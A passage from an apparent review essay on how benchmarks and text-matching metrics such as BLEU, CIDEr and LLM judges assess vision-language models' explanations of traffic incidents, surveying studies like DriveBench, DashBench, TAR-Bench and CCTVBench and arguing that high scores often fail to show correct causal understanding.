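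Averages over 500 questions also hide that an explanation with the wrong reason can score much higher than one with the right reason. In one example, the question was whether the vehicle needed to accelerate and why. The reference answer was no, because a vehicle ahead was stopping. The model also answered no, but its reason was that the vehicle was already driving at the speed limit. This answer had a CIDEr score of 178. Another answer correctly gave a stationary truck as the reason for slowing, but the reference called it a "van", and the answer scored 35. A third correctly said that the vehicle was stopping for red lights, but scored 19 because the reference was just "Stop, Red light".

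Comparing different kinds of answerer on the same questions produces some of the strangest results. Vicuna-7B below is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the driving questions without giving it any images.

| Answerer | Correct according to Lingo-Judge (%) | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw five frames | 96.6 | 81.0 | 361.8 |
| People who saw one frame | 81.8 | 10.6 | 64.5 |
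| LingoQA's own model, five frames | 60.8 | 15.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4V, five frames | 59.6 | 6.3 | 42.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, no images | 38.8 | 10.1 | 51.0 |

The model without images scores higher than GPT-4V on BLEU and CIDEr, although it is right far less often. On BLEU, it also comes within a point of the people who saw one frame. It had learned from fine-tuning how answers in this dataset are usually worded.

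Lingo-Judge avoids much of this, but it has no access to the video and is specialised for short answers in LingoQA's style. It scored FUYU, a model that gives long and mostly wrong answers, at 45.4%, while people scored it at 17.7%. Marcu and colleagues also list cases where Lingo-Judge graded a reason incorrectly. In one, the driver was checking that the traffic light stayed green and watching the left lane before moving into it. The model's answer described watching a bus lane to keep a safe distance from it, and Lingo-Judge marked this correct.

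### Scores when the images are missing

If a score measures how well a model explains a scene, it should fall sharply when the model cannot see the scene. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They ran 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, blur or camera failure), and black images that left the model only the text of the question.

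The main comparison uses 1,261 questions on 200 scenes. Perception questions ask about surrounding objects, such as which way a car is moving. Behaviour questions ask how the ego vehicle will move, prediction questions ask what it should notice next, and planning questions ask what it should do, sometimes with a reason. The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and BLEU and ROUGE-L on open questions. They also had GPT-3.5 grade answers out of 100 against detailed criteria (the "GPT score" below). Each cell shows the result with clean images, then with no images. ROUGE-L is on a scale of 0 to 100.

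| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Accuracy | 59.0 → 59.5 | 60.0 → 23.5 | 56.5 → 58.5 |
| Perception | GPT score | 35.4 → 36.5 | 30.1 → 17.7 | 27.5 → 28.3 |
| Behaviour | Accuracy | 25.5 → 24.0 | 23.0 → 36.5 | 36.5 → 40.0 |
| Behaviour | GPT score | 45.4 → 50.0 | 51.3 → 39.5 | 37.9 → 39.2 |
| Prediction | GPT score | 51.3 → 49.1 | 49.4 → 5.6 | 45.1 → 4.9 |
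| Prediction | ROUGE-L | 19.7 → 18.6 | 23.4 → 16.1 | 19.4 → 18.8 |
| Planning | GPT score | 75.8 → 73.2 | 61.3 → 53.4 | 31.9 → 46.3 |
| Planning | ROUGE-L | 6.5 → 6.4 | 12.3 → 13.2 | 6.2 → 8.3 |

GPT-4o scored almost the same without images on every task. This is partly because the questions often say which camera shows an object and where the object appears in the image. From these details, a model can guess that an object near the centre of the front camera's image is a car going ahead. That guess may be right, so a similar score without images does not show that the answers were false.

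ROUGE-L was especially insensitive to the removal of images. On the prediction questions, Phi-3.5's GPT score fell from 45 to 5 without images, but its ROUGE-L score fell by less than one point. On planning, at least eight of the 12 models had a higher ROUGE-L score with no images than with clean ones. With only 61 prediction questions, small differences on that task mean little, but a 40-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

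The researchers also checked that their damaged images were harder to interpret. In fog, human accuracy on perception questions dropped from 93% to 33%, while GPT-4o's rose from 59% to 61%. The human test used only 15 scenes.

One of the models, DriveLM, had been fine-tuned on the dataset that DriveBench draws its questions from. Its ROUGE-L score on planning was 53.1 against GPT-4o's 6.5, yet its GPT score was lower, at 68.7 against 75.8. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of this fine-tuning came from learning the answer template. A typical reference answer says to keep going at the same speed, gives the reason as "there is no safety issue", and adds that the probability is high. If a model reproduces this 24-word answer but changes only the reason, replacing "no safety issue" with "a green light" in a scene that has no traffic light, BLEU is still about 0.79.

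Using a language model as the judge did not fully solve the problem either. In one planning example, the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. Given the image, Qwen2-VL-72B answered that the vehicle should stop for a stop sign, and the judge scored this answer 43 out of 100. Without the image, it invented a nearby pedestrian or stationary object as the reason to slow down or stop. The judge scored that answer 77 and praised its logical reasoning. The judging criteria reward clear justification and attention to safety, so an answer can score well by citing a made-up hazard.

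The models in DriveBench are old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the formulas for BLEU and ROUGE-L have not changed, and any model that learns the usual wording can still get higher scores for it.

### Recent papers that still use these scores

Sakajo, Takato and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction*, fine-tuned two VLMs on clips that show both the road and the driver. Annotators chose labels for each clip, and GPT-4o turned the labels into reference texts, which experts reviewed. The researchers scored the models' answers with BLEU and BERTScore. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's BLEU for describing events from 1.4 to 10.6 out of 100, and its BERTScore F1 from 0.834 to 0.897. The researchers take such gains as a sign that the models can learn the task correctly.

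Their own example gives reason for doubt. In the reference, the road is icy and the driver rolls through a junction at 8 mph.

| Model | What it said about the scene | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, fine-tuned | Dry road, rolling stop at 10 mph | 14.3 | 0.907 |
| Larger model, fine-tuned | Icy road, rolling stop at 10 mph, driver using aggressive language | 7.6 | 0.917 |
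| Smaller model, not fine-tuned | Snow-covered road, stop sign ahead | 0.6 | 0.837 |

BLEU gives its highest score to the answer that calls the road dry. BERTScore ranks the larger fine-tuned model first, but by only 0.01, and that model's answer includes aggressive language that the reference does not mention. The road surface also matters for the explanation. The reference advice for this clip is to come to a complete stop because ice lengthens stopping distances. A model that describes the road as dry might give the same advice, but it could not consistently give that reason.

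*Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Zarghani, Ebrahimi and Malekesfandiari, 2025) reports BLEU-4 scores of 0.72 on BDD-X and 0.75 on nuScenes, another driving dataset. These scores are very high for free text. However, the model also receives a written description of the driving context, such as "Slow down due to pedestrian crossing", so its input may already contain the reason it has to generate. Without the video, BLEU-4 was still 0.60.

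Zarghani and colleagues also had 50 people rate 100 explanations for relevance, clarity and helpfulness, with averages between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5. None of these ratings directly measures whether the stated cause is true, and a false cause can be relevant to the scene and clearly expressed. They plan to add ROUGE and METEOR to capture meaning better, but both would also give a reversed explanation substantial credit.

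CIDEr is also still used for traffic scenes. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* says it captures "grammar, importance, accuracy, and salience". It may do so when there are many references and the task is to describe what is in view. But the accuracy of a causal explanation also depends on how its parts are connected, which CIDEr measures only through short runs of words.

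### Where keyword scores are useful

Keyword scores are very quick to compute. BLEU took a tenth of a second on LingoQA's test set, while GPT-4 took over 13 minutes, too long for routine checks during training. Speed has become a weaker reason to use keyword scores since 2023, because language models are now much faster and cheaper to run, and Lingo-Judge needed only about ten seconds even then.

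A better argument for word-matching scores is that they are reproducible. With the same software and settings, the same two texts always get the same BLEU score, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. A language model's grade depends on its prompt. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a judge gave one answer 86 out of 100 when it had only the criteria and the reference. Adding the question lowered the grade to 65, and adding a description of the objects in the scene lowered it to 60. The lower grades were probably more accurate, but results from two papers with different prompts would not be comparable.

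Keyword scores can also catch omissions, which are a common error in explanations. For example, a fine-tuned VLM blamed a collision on a stalled white car and left out a black SUV's unsafe lane change. A keyword list containing "SUV" and "lane change" would flag that answer. This applies to keyword recall and other scores that measure how much of the reference an answer covers. It applies much less to BLEU, which measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference. BLEU penalises short answers, but a long answer can leave out the cause without incurring that penalty.

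A low keyword score is more informative than a high one. A missing keyword is a good reason for someone to recheck the answer, though the model may have written "lorry" where the list has "truck". If all the keywords are there, the model may still have written that the SUV did not change lanes, or that it changed lanes because of the crash. A model can also get full recall by listing everything in view. Checking the direction of a cause requires a method that represents direction, such as an LLM judge with explicit causal criteria or a comparison of causal graphs.

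## Tests on real traffic video: events recognised, causes misstated

Most recent benchmarks of traffic incidents use an LLM judge or multiple-choice questions, so a correct cause in unusual wording can earn full credit. On DashBench, the benchmark of Manalu and colleagues, GPT-5 flagged an unusual or dangerous event in 97.83% of the clips but explained it correctly in only 46.52%. The results do not show how many of the errors in its explanations concerned the cause.

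### DashBench

DashBench has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. Of these, 890 show collisions and 819 show other hazards, such as a truck out of control, an animal on the road or a driver running a red light. OpenAI's o3 model drafted a one-sentence reference for each clip from three frames and the category name. A person corrected the draft against the full set of frames, and three other people had to agree on the result.

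Manalu and colleagues tested 25 models: GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, 16 general-purpose models that anyone can download, and seven that their developers had fine-tuned on driving data. They gave each model several prompts about each clip. In two prompts, they asked what was unusual or what was dangerous. In another, they asked for a detailed description without hinting at danger. They also defined a "corner case" (a rare and potentially hazardous situation) in one prompt and asked the model to find one. In a further prompt, they asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening, with a reason. Both of GPT-5's headline figures come from this last prompt. To compare the written answers with the references, they used DeepSeek-V3, an LLM judge whose verdicts agreed closely with people's.

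| Model (billions of parameters) | Flagged an event (%) | Gave a correct reason (%) | Correct on average over five prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.83 | 46.52 | 34.75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.85 | 39.58 | 34.41 |
| Qwen3-VL (235) | 72.03 | 25.92 | 20.67 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 74.96 | 22.00 | 18.48 |
| MiniCPM4.5 (8) | 87.53 | 17.27 | 12.34 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9) | 35.34 | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video (7) | 67.12 | 2.00 | 1.57 |

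Manalu and colleagues report that models scored on average 55 percentage points lower at explaining an event than at flagging it, although their scores for individual models give a difference of about 54. The average covers only 17 models, because the seven specialists and one other model could not reliably produce the format the prompt required.

On the other four prompts, the best specialist averaged 10.01% and the worst 0.32%. The specialists are too small to compare fairly with GPT-5, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 17.6% on the same prompts without special training on driving. CrashChat, the specialist in crash videos, averaged 5.91%. In one clip, a motorcycle rides towards the camera against the traffic. When asked to describe the clip in detail, CrashChat mentioned an auto-rickshaw, the clothes of people at the roadside and power lines, but not the oncoming motorcycle.

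### Detection scores without uneventful clips

Every category in DashBench is some kind of incident, so a program that always answered "true" would score 100% on detection. GPT-5's score of 97.83% therefore shows that it rarely outputs "false" when there is an incident, but not that it can tell incidents from ordinary driving. The prompt also encourages the answer "true", because it allows for a normal situation but then includes the question "What unusual or dangerous event is happening in this scene?" However, GLM-4.1V-Thinking flagged only 35% of clips, so the wording does not force a model to answer "true".

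A "true" answer also doesn't mean that the model noticed the right event. In 134 clips, the category is only that a car or truck overtakes the ego vehicle. GPT-5 answered "true" for all but about 37 clips in the whole benchmark, so it must have done so for at least about 97 of these 134. Some of them may show a dangerous cut-in, but the benchmark has no uneventful clips, so we cannot know whether GPT-5 would also have answered "true" for ordinary overtaking.

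TAR-Bench, the test set in *From Detection to Understanding*, avoids this problem. It has 80 clips from 17 public traffic videos, and its yes-or-no questions come in pairs, one with the right answer "yes" and the other "no". This exposed a bias in VAD-R1, a model specialised in spotting anomalies in video, which answered "No" 94% of the time and got 51.3% right, about the same as guessing. On the "yes" questions alone, it would have scored under 10%, while a model that almost always answered "Yes" would have had a nearly perfect score.

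On these balanced questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.4% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 72.5%. The questions are harder than DashBench's because the answer can depend on a detail, as in "Does a silver hatchback collide with the black SUV?" The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, scores this far below 100% make it doubtful that models of that generation could recognise events reliably.

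*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026) also tests for false alarms, by including ordinary driving in about 27% of its more than 600 dashcam clips. Annotators answered 28 fixed questions about the clips, from the weather to who was at fault and what could have prevented the incident. In a public competition on this dataset, the best of 59 teams averaged 65.8% accuracy. Damodharan and colleagues think the errors were "likely" concentrated in questions about causes and about relations between road users, but this cannot be confirmed from the average because they give no scores for individual questions.

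### One verdict for several kinds of error

Because DashBench's judge gives a single verdict on cause, road users and timing, an answer fails if it blames the wrong road user, but also if it omits an important one or leaves out how sudden the event was. Leaving timing aside, we can write the chance that an answer passes as

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(E)\,P(R \mid E)\,P(C \mid E, R)$$

where $E$ means that the model reports the right event, $R$ that it has the right road users and $C$ that it gives the right cause. For GPT-5 the product is about 0.465. With invented figures, GPT-5 might report the right event in 98% of clips, have the right road users in 95% of those, and then get the cause right only half the time. It might also report the right event in only 55% of clips, have the right road users in 90% of those, and then get the cause right 94% of the time. Both sets of figures give 46.5%, but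 causal errors are common under one and rare under the other.

In most of the published examples, the model failed to perceive the event. The 241-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 reported a cyclist crossing the road at night when in fact a pedestrian had stepped into the lane. Gemini-3-Flash described a white car making an illegal U-turn and missed a motorcycle riding the wrong way. When a car drove into the side of a tram, GLM-4.1V-Thinking described a probable near-collision. Manalu and colleagues also name missed incidents and invented road users as the most common failures, but do not count them.

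One of their examples does contain an explicit false cause. The door of a white car opens suddenly, a motorcycle hits it and scrapes along it, and the rider falls to the ground. LLaVA-Next-Video's answer described a collision between two cars and attributed it to one driver running a red light. It omitted the motorcycle, the open door and the fallen rider. The explanation is coherent and would fit many real crashes, but anyone who relied on it would look for a driver who ran a red light rather than a person who opened a car door into traffic.

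This false cause may well have come from the prompt, which defines a corner case and gives "a car running a red light" as one example. LLaVA-Next-Video is also one of the weakest models in DashBench, so the case illustrates the error but does not show that strong models often make it.

GPT-5's results across prompts are another reason not to count every failure as a causal error. On the same clips and with the same judge, 19.95% of its answers passed when the prompt asked what was unusual, and 46.52% passed when it asked for a verdict and a reason. GPT-5 had the same general knowledge of what causes crashes in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from which event it reported and how completely. If a clip contains two odd things and the model correctly describes the one that is not in the reference, the judge still marks the answer wrong.

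### More relevant frames and less hallucination

A model cannot explain an event that falls between the frames it receives. To measure how much this mattered, Manalu and colleagues took the 823 clips in which the incident fills less than half the running time and drew all 16 frames from the incident. GPT-5's average rose from 34.41% to 38.20% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 33.67% to 37.98%. Three smaller models gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Giving GPT-5 32 frames of the incident instead of 16 did not improve its average further, so a shortage of relevant frames explains only a small part of the failures.

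The narrower window can also remove useful context. GPT-5's score on what was unusual fell slightly, from 20.90% to 19.68%, and Manalu and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see normal driving to judge what is abnormal. A model may also need earlier footage to identify causes, since a window that starts when a car begins to skid may leave out the swerve that caused the skid.

They also tried three ways to reduce hallucination without retraining, all on the small version of InternVL3.5, which averaged 8.64%. The most successful runs the model twice, with the frames in their true order and with the frames shuffled. Each run gives every possible next token a score $\ell$, and the method combines the scores:

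$$\ell_{\text{final}} = \ell_{\text{ordered}} + 0.5\,(\ell_{\text{ordered}} - \ell_{\text{shuffled}})$$

This favours tokens that fit the true order of events better than the shuffled order. Tokens the model would produce with either order, perhaps because they are common in text about crashes, get no boost. The average rose to 9.80%. A similar method, comparing the full set of frames with a single frame, reached 9.00%. Having the model describe the video before answering lowered the average to 7.23%, perhaps because errors in the description carried over into the answer. Because the baseline is so weak, the experiment provides little evidence about whether such methods would help a strong model.

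### Root causes in TAR-Bench

TAR-Bench comes closer to testing causal understanding separately because some of its multiple-choice questions are specifically about the cause. After fine-tuning on a large set of similar tasks, a Qwen3-VL-8B model correctly answered 79.3% of the 29 root-cause questions and 90.2% of the other 51. *From Detection to Understanding* says this suggests that the model is better at recognising an incident than at identifying its cause.

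That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The model answered 23 of the 29 root-cause questions correctly, and 46 of the 51 questions of the other kind. At the higher rate, it would have got 26 of the root-cause questions right, so the gap amounts to three questions. If both kinds of question were equally hard, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, by Fisher's exact test. That calculation also treats the questions as independent, although several clips may come from the same video.

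The making of TAR-Bench provides better evidence that models misattribute causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced an account of each video, and Gemma-4-31B generated questions and answers from that account alone. Four experts then checked the drafts against the videos and corrected 37.1% of the answers. Most corrections concerned small details such as a car's colour, but in roughly 5–10% of the items for each task, they changed who was responsible, how the events were causally related or what had happened.

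One of these drafts gave the root cause as a black sedan's failure to obey traffic signals. In the corrected answer, a white sedan committed the same violation. Gemma wrote the draft from Gemini's description of the scene, without access to the video, so we cannot tell which model introduced the mistake. The experts divided the items between them, so we also don't know how often two of them would have agreed on who was responsible.

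### Benchmarks where causes are not the hardest part

Several benchmarks do not show models doing worse on questions about causes than on questions about what is in view, which would be expected if they generally recognised events but misstated causes. *CrashSight* (2026), by Gan, Ma and colleagues, has 250 clips of crashes and near-misses from roadside cameras, with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Fault questions ask for the primary cause or the traffic violation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

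| Answerer | Who was involved | How the crash unfolded | Fault | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on CrashSight | 63.2 | 68.7 | 83.9 | 76.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 58.1 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| Human experts, by majority vote | 94.7 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 94.8 |

Gan and colleagues tested only three small models, but all three did better at determining fault than at identifying the vehicles and people involved. They conclude that the main difficulty is seeing the scene from a roadside camera, not reasoning about it in language.

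High scores on fault questions may also reflect good guesses. Gan and colleagues suggest that these questions became easier after fine-tuning partly because the same causes recur across training examples. A model that had learned which causes are common could sometimes pick the right one without identifying the cars. Running the models without video, as Xie and colleagues did for DriveBench, would show how often this happens, but CrashSight's results include no such run. Some of the clips last over a minute, and eight evenly spaced frames could miss the collision. A correct answer about fault would then have to come from the surrounding frames and general knowledge.

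*UDVideoQA* has 28,800 questions on ten-second clips from cameras at city junctions. A typical counterfactual question is whether a motorcycle would have cleared the junction before a pedestrian if the light had been green. On the morning clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.70% of the counterfactual questions correctly but only 22.22% of those about objects and their attributes. *UDVideoQA* attributes the high counterfactual scores to common sense, which can supply an answer even if the model has not seen the scene clearly.

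However, the size of the gap is unreliable. On the afternoon clips, it shrinks to 72.56% against 65.44%. All ten models' morning scores on attributes are whole multiples of 1/36, which suggests that those scores are based on only a few dozen questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, although people checked a sample of its verdicts. Many questions in the cause-and-effect category do not ask for a cause; for example, one asks whether any vehicle moved closer in the final three seconds.

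The answer that added an invented pedestrian to a real collision also comes from *UDVideoQA*. *UDVideoQA* gives no count of such cases, so the example shows only that the error occurs, not how often.

*RoadSocial* (Parikh, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models "why" questions about videos from the social network X, using a test set of about 1,200 videos. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a reference answer, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the reasons were true. GPT-4o averaged 70.8 on "why" questions, 70.2 on describing the event and 66.6 on naming the key road users. Gemini 1.5 Pro also explained events about as well as it described them, scoring 61.4 and 61.9. Dolphins, the only driving specialist, was clearly worse at explaining events (25.2) than at describing them (35.8). These models are now old.

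A language model wrote the reference reasons by combining a summary of each video with the posts and replies about it. Parikh and colleagues removed details that nobody could infer from the video, and experts checked the results, but the reasons may still reflect commenters' opinions about who was to blame.

Fine-tuning on RoadSocial raised the "why" score of a general model, LLaVA-OV-7B, from 51.7 to 68.7. The best specialist model on DashBench, which averaged 10.01%, is also a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RoadSocial's training videos. The scores are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to match one dataset's reasons and still explain other incidents poorly.

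### Right answers and the wrong camera

A correct cause is less reassuring if the model cannot locate the evidence for it. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi et al., 2026) tests this with six still images taken at the same moment by cameras around a car. Its 122 questions ask why a conflict or risk exists, what would happen under changed conditions, or what a road user is about to do. The model must name the camera that shows the evidence, or answer that none does. Claude was correct on 82.6% of questions, GPT-5.4 on 77.5% and Gemini on 74.1%.

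Across six models, Wang and colleagues count 192 of 732 trials in which a model chose the wrong camera but gave the right answer. They take these as signs of shortcuts or misattributed evidence. But the answers come from a separate run, in which the model received only the image from the correct camera. A wrong choice among the six cameras in one run therefore doesn't show that the model answered for the wrong reason in the other.

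In another run, the models chose a camera and answered the question at the same time. The published scores for this run, such as 73.2% for Claude on multiple-choice questions, count only the cases in which both were correct. They do not show how often a model answered correctly but cited the wrong camera.

One weak model, Qwen2.5-VL, also inflates the count of 192, accounting for 86 of these trials. It chose the right camera only 12.6% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random from the seven options. It never chose correctly when the evidence was in front, so it may have failed to match the camera names to the images. Without Qwen2.5-VL, the count is 106 of 610, or 17%.

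The results by direction are more informative, because the published percentages imply that the evidence was in the front view for 88 of the 122 questions, and always naming the front camera would therefore score about 72%. For the 26 questions with evidence at the side, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 chose the correct camera only 46–58% of the time. When given the correct image, they answered 73–85% of these questions correctly in multiple-choice form, so finding the relevant image seems to have been harder than answering from it.

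### Poor perception or poor causal judgement

Better vision might correct many of the wrong explanations. The GPT-5 version in DashBench dates from August 2025, and even the newest proprietary models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. The scores are therefore better evidence about kinds of failure than about how often the best current models fail. But perception is still a problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses across models on 2,876 short questions that people find easy, with tasks ranging from reading text to following objects. The questions are not about traffic, so the results don't show how many false causes these weaknesses produce.

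A benchmark could measure causal errors more directly by scoring the event, the road users and the cause separately. It could then report how often the cause is wrong among answers that have the event and the road users right, which is $1 - P(C \mid E, R)$ in the formula above. None of the results from these benchmarks include this rate. It would depend on whether the reference answer allows for several true causes.

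Even this rate would not explain why a model gets a cause wrong. The model that named a stalled white car as the cause, rather than a black SUV's unsafe lane change, may have missed the lane change because the SUV was too small in the frame. In that case, a closer view should correct the explanation. Or the model may have learned from its training text to name stalled cars as causes, and would do so however clear the picture was. A wrong answer about a single recording is consistent with both possibilities. Distinguishing them requires pairs of videos that differ only in the relevant detail.

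## Controlled tests of direction, order and relevance

Researchers test whether a model gets a relation wrong, rather than failing to see the objects involved, by keeping the objects the same and changing only how they are related. The simplest test swaps two nouns in a caption, as in "The lorry hit the taxi" and "The taxi hit the lorry", so the model has to work out which vehicle hit the other to choose the right caption for a photograph.

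### Image-text models and word order

Researchers first ran such tests on models like CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image rather than writing text. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) named the resulting failure after the bag of words, a text without its word order. A model that treats captions this way gives a caption and its reordered version nearly the same score.

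A likely reason is the way these models learn. For a batch of $N$ images $I_i$ with captions $T_i$ and matching scores $s$, half of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(I_i,T_j)}}$$

and the other half does the same with images and captions exchanged. The loss is low when each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. If no other caption mentions both a lorry and a taxi, the words alone identify the right one, so the model gains almost nothing by learning who hit whom.

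*Winoground* (2022) tests whether models can match images to captions that contain the same words in a different order. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), which uses the same test, describes 400 sets of two images and their two matching captions. A model passes the text score if it scores the right caption higher for both images, the image score if it scores the right image higher for both captions, and the group score if it does both. A model that assigned matching scores at random would pass the text score 25% of the time, and likewise the image score. It would pass the group score one time in six (16.7%), because both correct pairings must outscore both incorrect ones.

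In one subset, the two images come from the same series, so they probably differ in little besides what the captions describe. Crowd workers passed the group test on 91.3% of these sets and CLIP on none. One would expect a model that ignores word order to score below chance, since it ranks the same caption higher whichever image it gets.

Some of the failures on Winoground have other causes. In the subset that depends on what a speaker implies (pragmatics), people passed only 41.2% of the group tests. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical text.

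The later paper *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to how CLIP compares image and text, not to how it handles either alone. Unlike CLIP, the VLMs that now explain traffic pass the image vectors to a full language model. Such a model can tell the two lorry sentences apart as text, but it remains uncertain how far the image determines which one it produces.

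### Reversed causes in photographs

Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, applied the same idea to causes. They took "why" questions from VQA and VCR, two existing sets of questions about photographs, and turned each question and its answer into a pair of captions. In one pair, the first caption gives rain as the cause of a woman holding an umbrella, and the second gives her holding the umbrella as the cause of the rain. The tests, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, have 1,947 and 3,511 items. Each item has 12 versions with different connecting phrases, such as "is due to" and "lead to". Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

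| Model | VQA-Causal (%) | VCR-Causal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| NegCLIP | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5, no images | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 42.0 | 43.7 |

The models erred even though they could usually recognize what was in the photographs. In a control test, Weng and colleagues split each correct VQA-Causal caption into two plain statements and added two false ones with a changed object or activity. The nine matching models ranked both true statements above both false ones for 72–96% of images, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

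NegCLIP is a version of CLIP whose developers fine-tuned it on reordered captions to make it sensitive to word order. It averaged 50.9%, about the same as guessing, but its accuracy varied with the connecting phrase. It averaged 64.8% on the seven phrases that put the effect first, such as "is due to", and 31.4% on the five that put the cause first, such as "result in". These two figures add up to about 96%. They would add up to exactly 100% for a model that ignored the connecting phrase and simply favored sentences that mention the effect first. So NegCLIP responds to the order of the events in the sentence, but apparently almost regardless of what the connecting phrase means.

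Qwen3-VL's 42% is too far below half to be due to chance with this many pairs. The model favours the reversed caption, possibly because of how the question was worded. Weng and colleagues asked whether each caption reflected "the proper causal relationship" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the model could not reason in writing before answering.

The test also measures vision less than its name suggests. People know without seeing a photograph that an umbrella does not cause rain. Vicuna, a language model that received no images, scored higher on VCR-Causal than every model with images except LLaVA 1.6. A more capable language model could probably solve many of the pairs from the text alone, in which case a high score would show general knowledge rather than a correct reading of the scene.

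Weng and colleagues blame the training captions, which rarely state causes. They found a causal phrase in 4,026 of about 5.2 million captions from one large collection and in 53 of 415,795 from another. This explanation is plausible for CLIP, which learns language mainly from captions, but less convincing for Qwen3-VL, whose language model has also learned from ordinary text, where "because" is common.

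### Causal links where there are none

In a test with two captions, the model is told that a link exists and only has to identify its direction. VERHallu, the *Mr. Bean* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adds the option that two events are unrelated. In its classification task, the model decides whether event A caused event B, B caused A, or neither. Similar tasks cover the order of events and events that form part of larger ones. In another task, the model gets a question about why a person did something and seven possible answers, four of them wrong but written to sound plausible. A final task repeats such questions with an unrelated video, so the model should decline to answer.

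| Answerer | Why? (%) | Causal link (%) | Order (%) | Unrelated video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 14.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Always "none" | – | 81.9 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.8 | 14.9 | 24.9 | 50.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 15.9 | 47.3 | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 24.5 | 32.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| People | 94.9 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 96.8 |

The "always none" row follows from the published counts, since 1,238 of the 1,511 causal pairs have no link. Thirteen of the 14 open models nevertheless scored below 33.3% on causal links because they reported a cause for almost every pair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy and its success rate on the real links imply that it correctly answered "none" for only about 7% of the unrelated pairs. On the 273 pairs with a real link, it gave the right direction 49.8% of the time, about the same as if it had always given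 one direction.

VideoLLaMA3 did better overall because it answered "none" much more often, but it identified only 28.6% of the real links. The accuracy figures therefore mostly reflect how often a model answers "none".

The results on order should be read with some caution. The prompt defines "Before" as event B happening before event A, and a model could easily read the label the other way round. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 200 randomly chosen items per question type. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which people behave oddly, so a model that relies on what usually happens will do worse than it would on ordinary footage. The clips are therefore a poor guide to routine driving, but perhaps a fair analogy for accidents, where someone has usually done something unexpected.

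### Matched accident videos

Traffic footage rarely comes in pairs that differ in only one respect. For *CCTVBench*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such pairs with a video generator. They kept the opening of 305 accident recordings and generated a new continuation for each without the accident, keeping the road, lighting and camera angle as close to the original as possible. GPT-5 then wrote 1,776 pairs of questions, which people checked. At most one question in each pair can be true.

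An invented pair might ask whether a van's lane change caused the collision and whether the van's sudden braking caused it. If the lane change was the cause, the right answers are:

| Question | Accident video | Accident-free version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lane change cause the collision? | Yes | No |
| Did the sudden braking cause the collision? | No | No |

A model gets credit only if all four answers are right. Suppose it ignored the videos and answered "yes" at random with probability $p$. Its chance of passing would be

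$$p(1-p)^3$$

which is 6.25% for a coin toss and reaches its maximum, 10.5%, at $p = 1/4$. Eight of the ten open models scored below that maximum, and the best of them, InternVL3.5-8B, reached only 11.4%.

Zhou and colleagues split the failures into four types, which can overlap. The model may answer "no" to the true question about the accident video (omission) or "yes" to the false alternative (swap). It may answer "yes" to either question about the accident-free version (negative hallucination). It may also answer "yes" to both questions about the same video, even though both answers can't be right. The last two columns below, calculated from the published scores, give the share of failed pairs with an omission or swap and the share with a negative hallucination. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those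 whose correct answer is "no".

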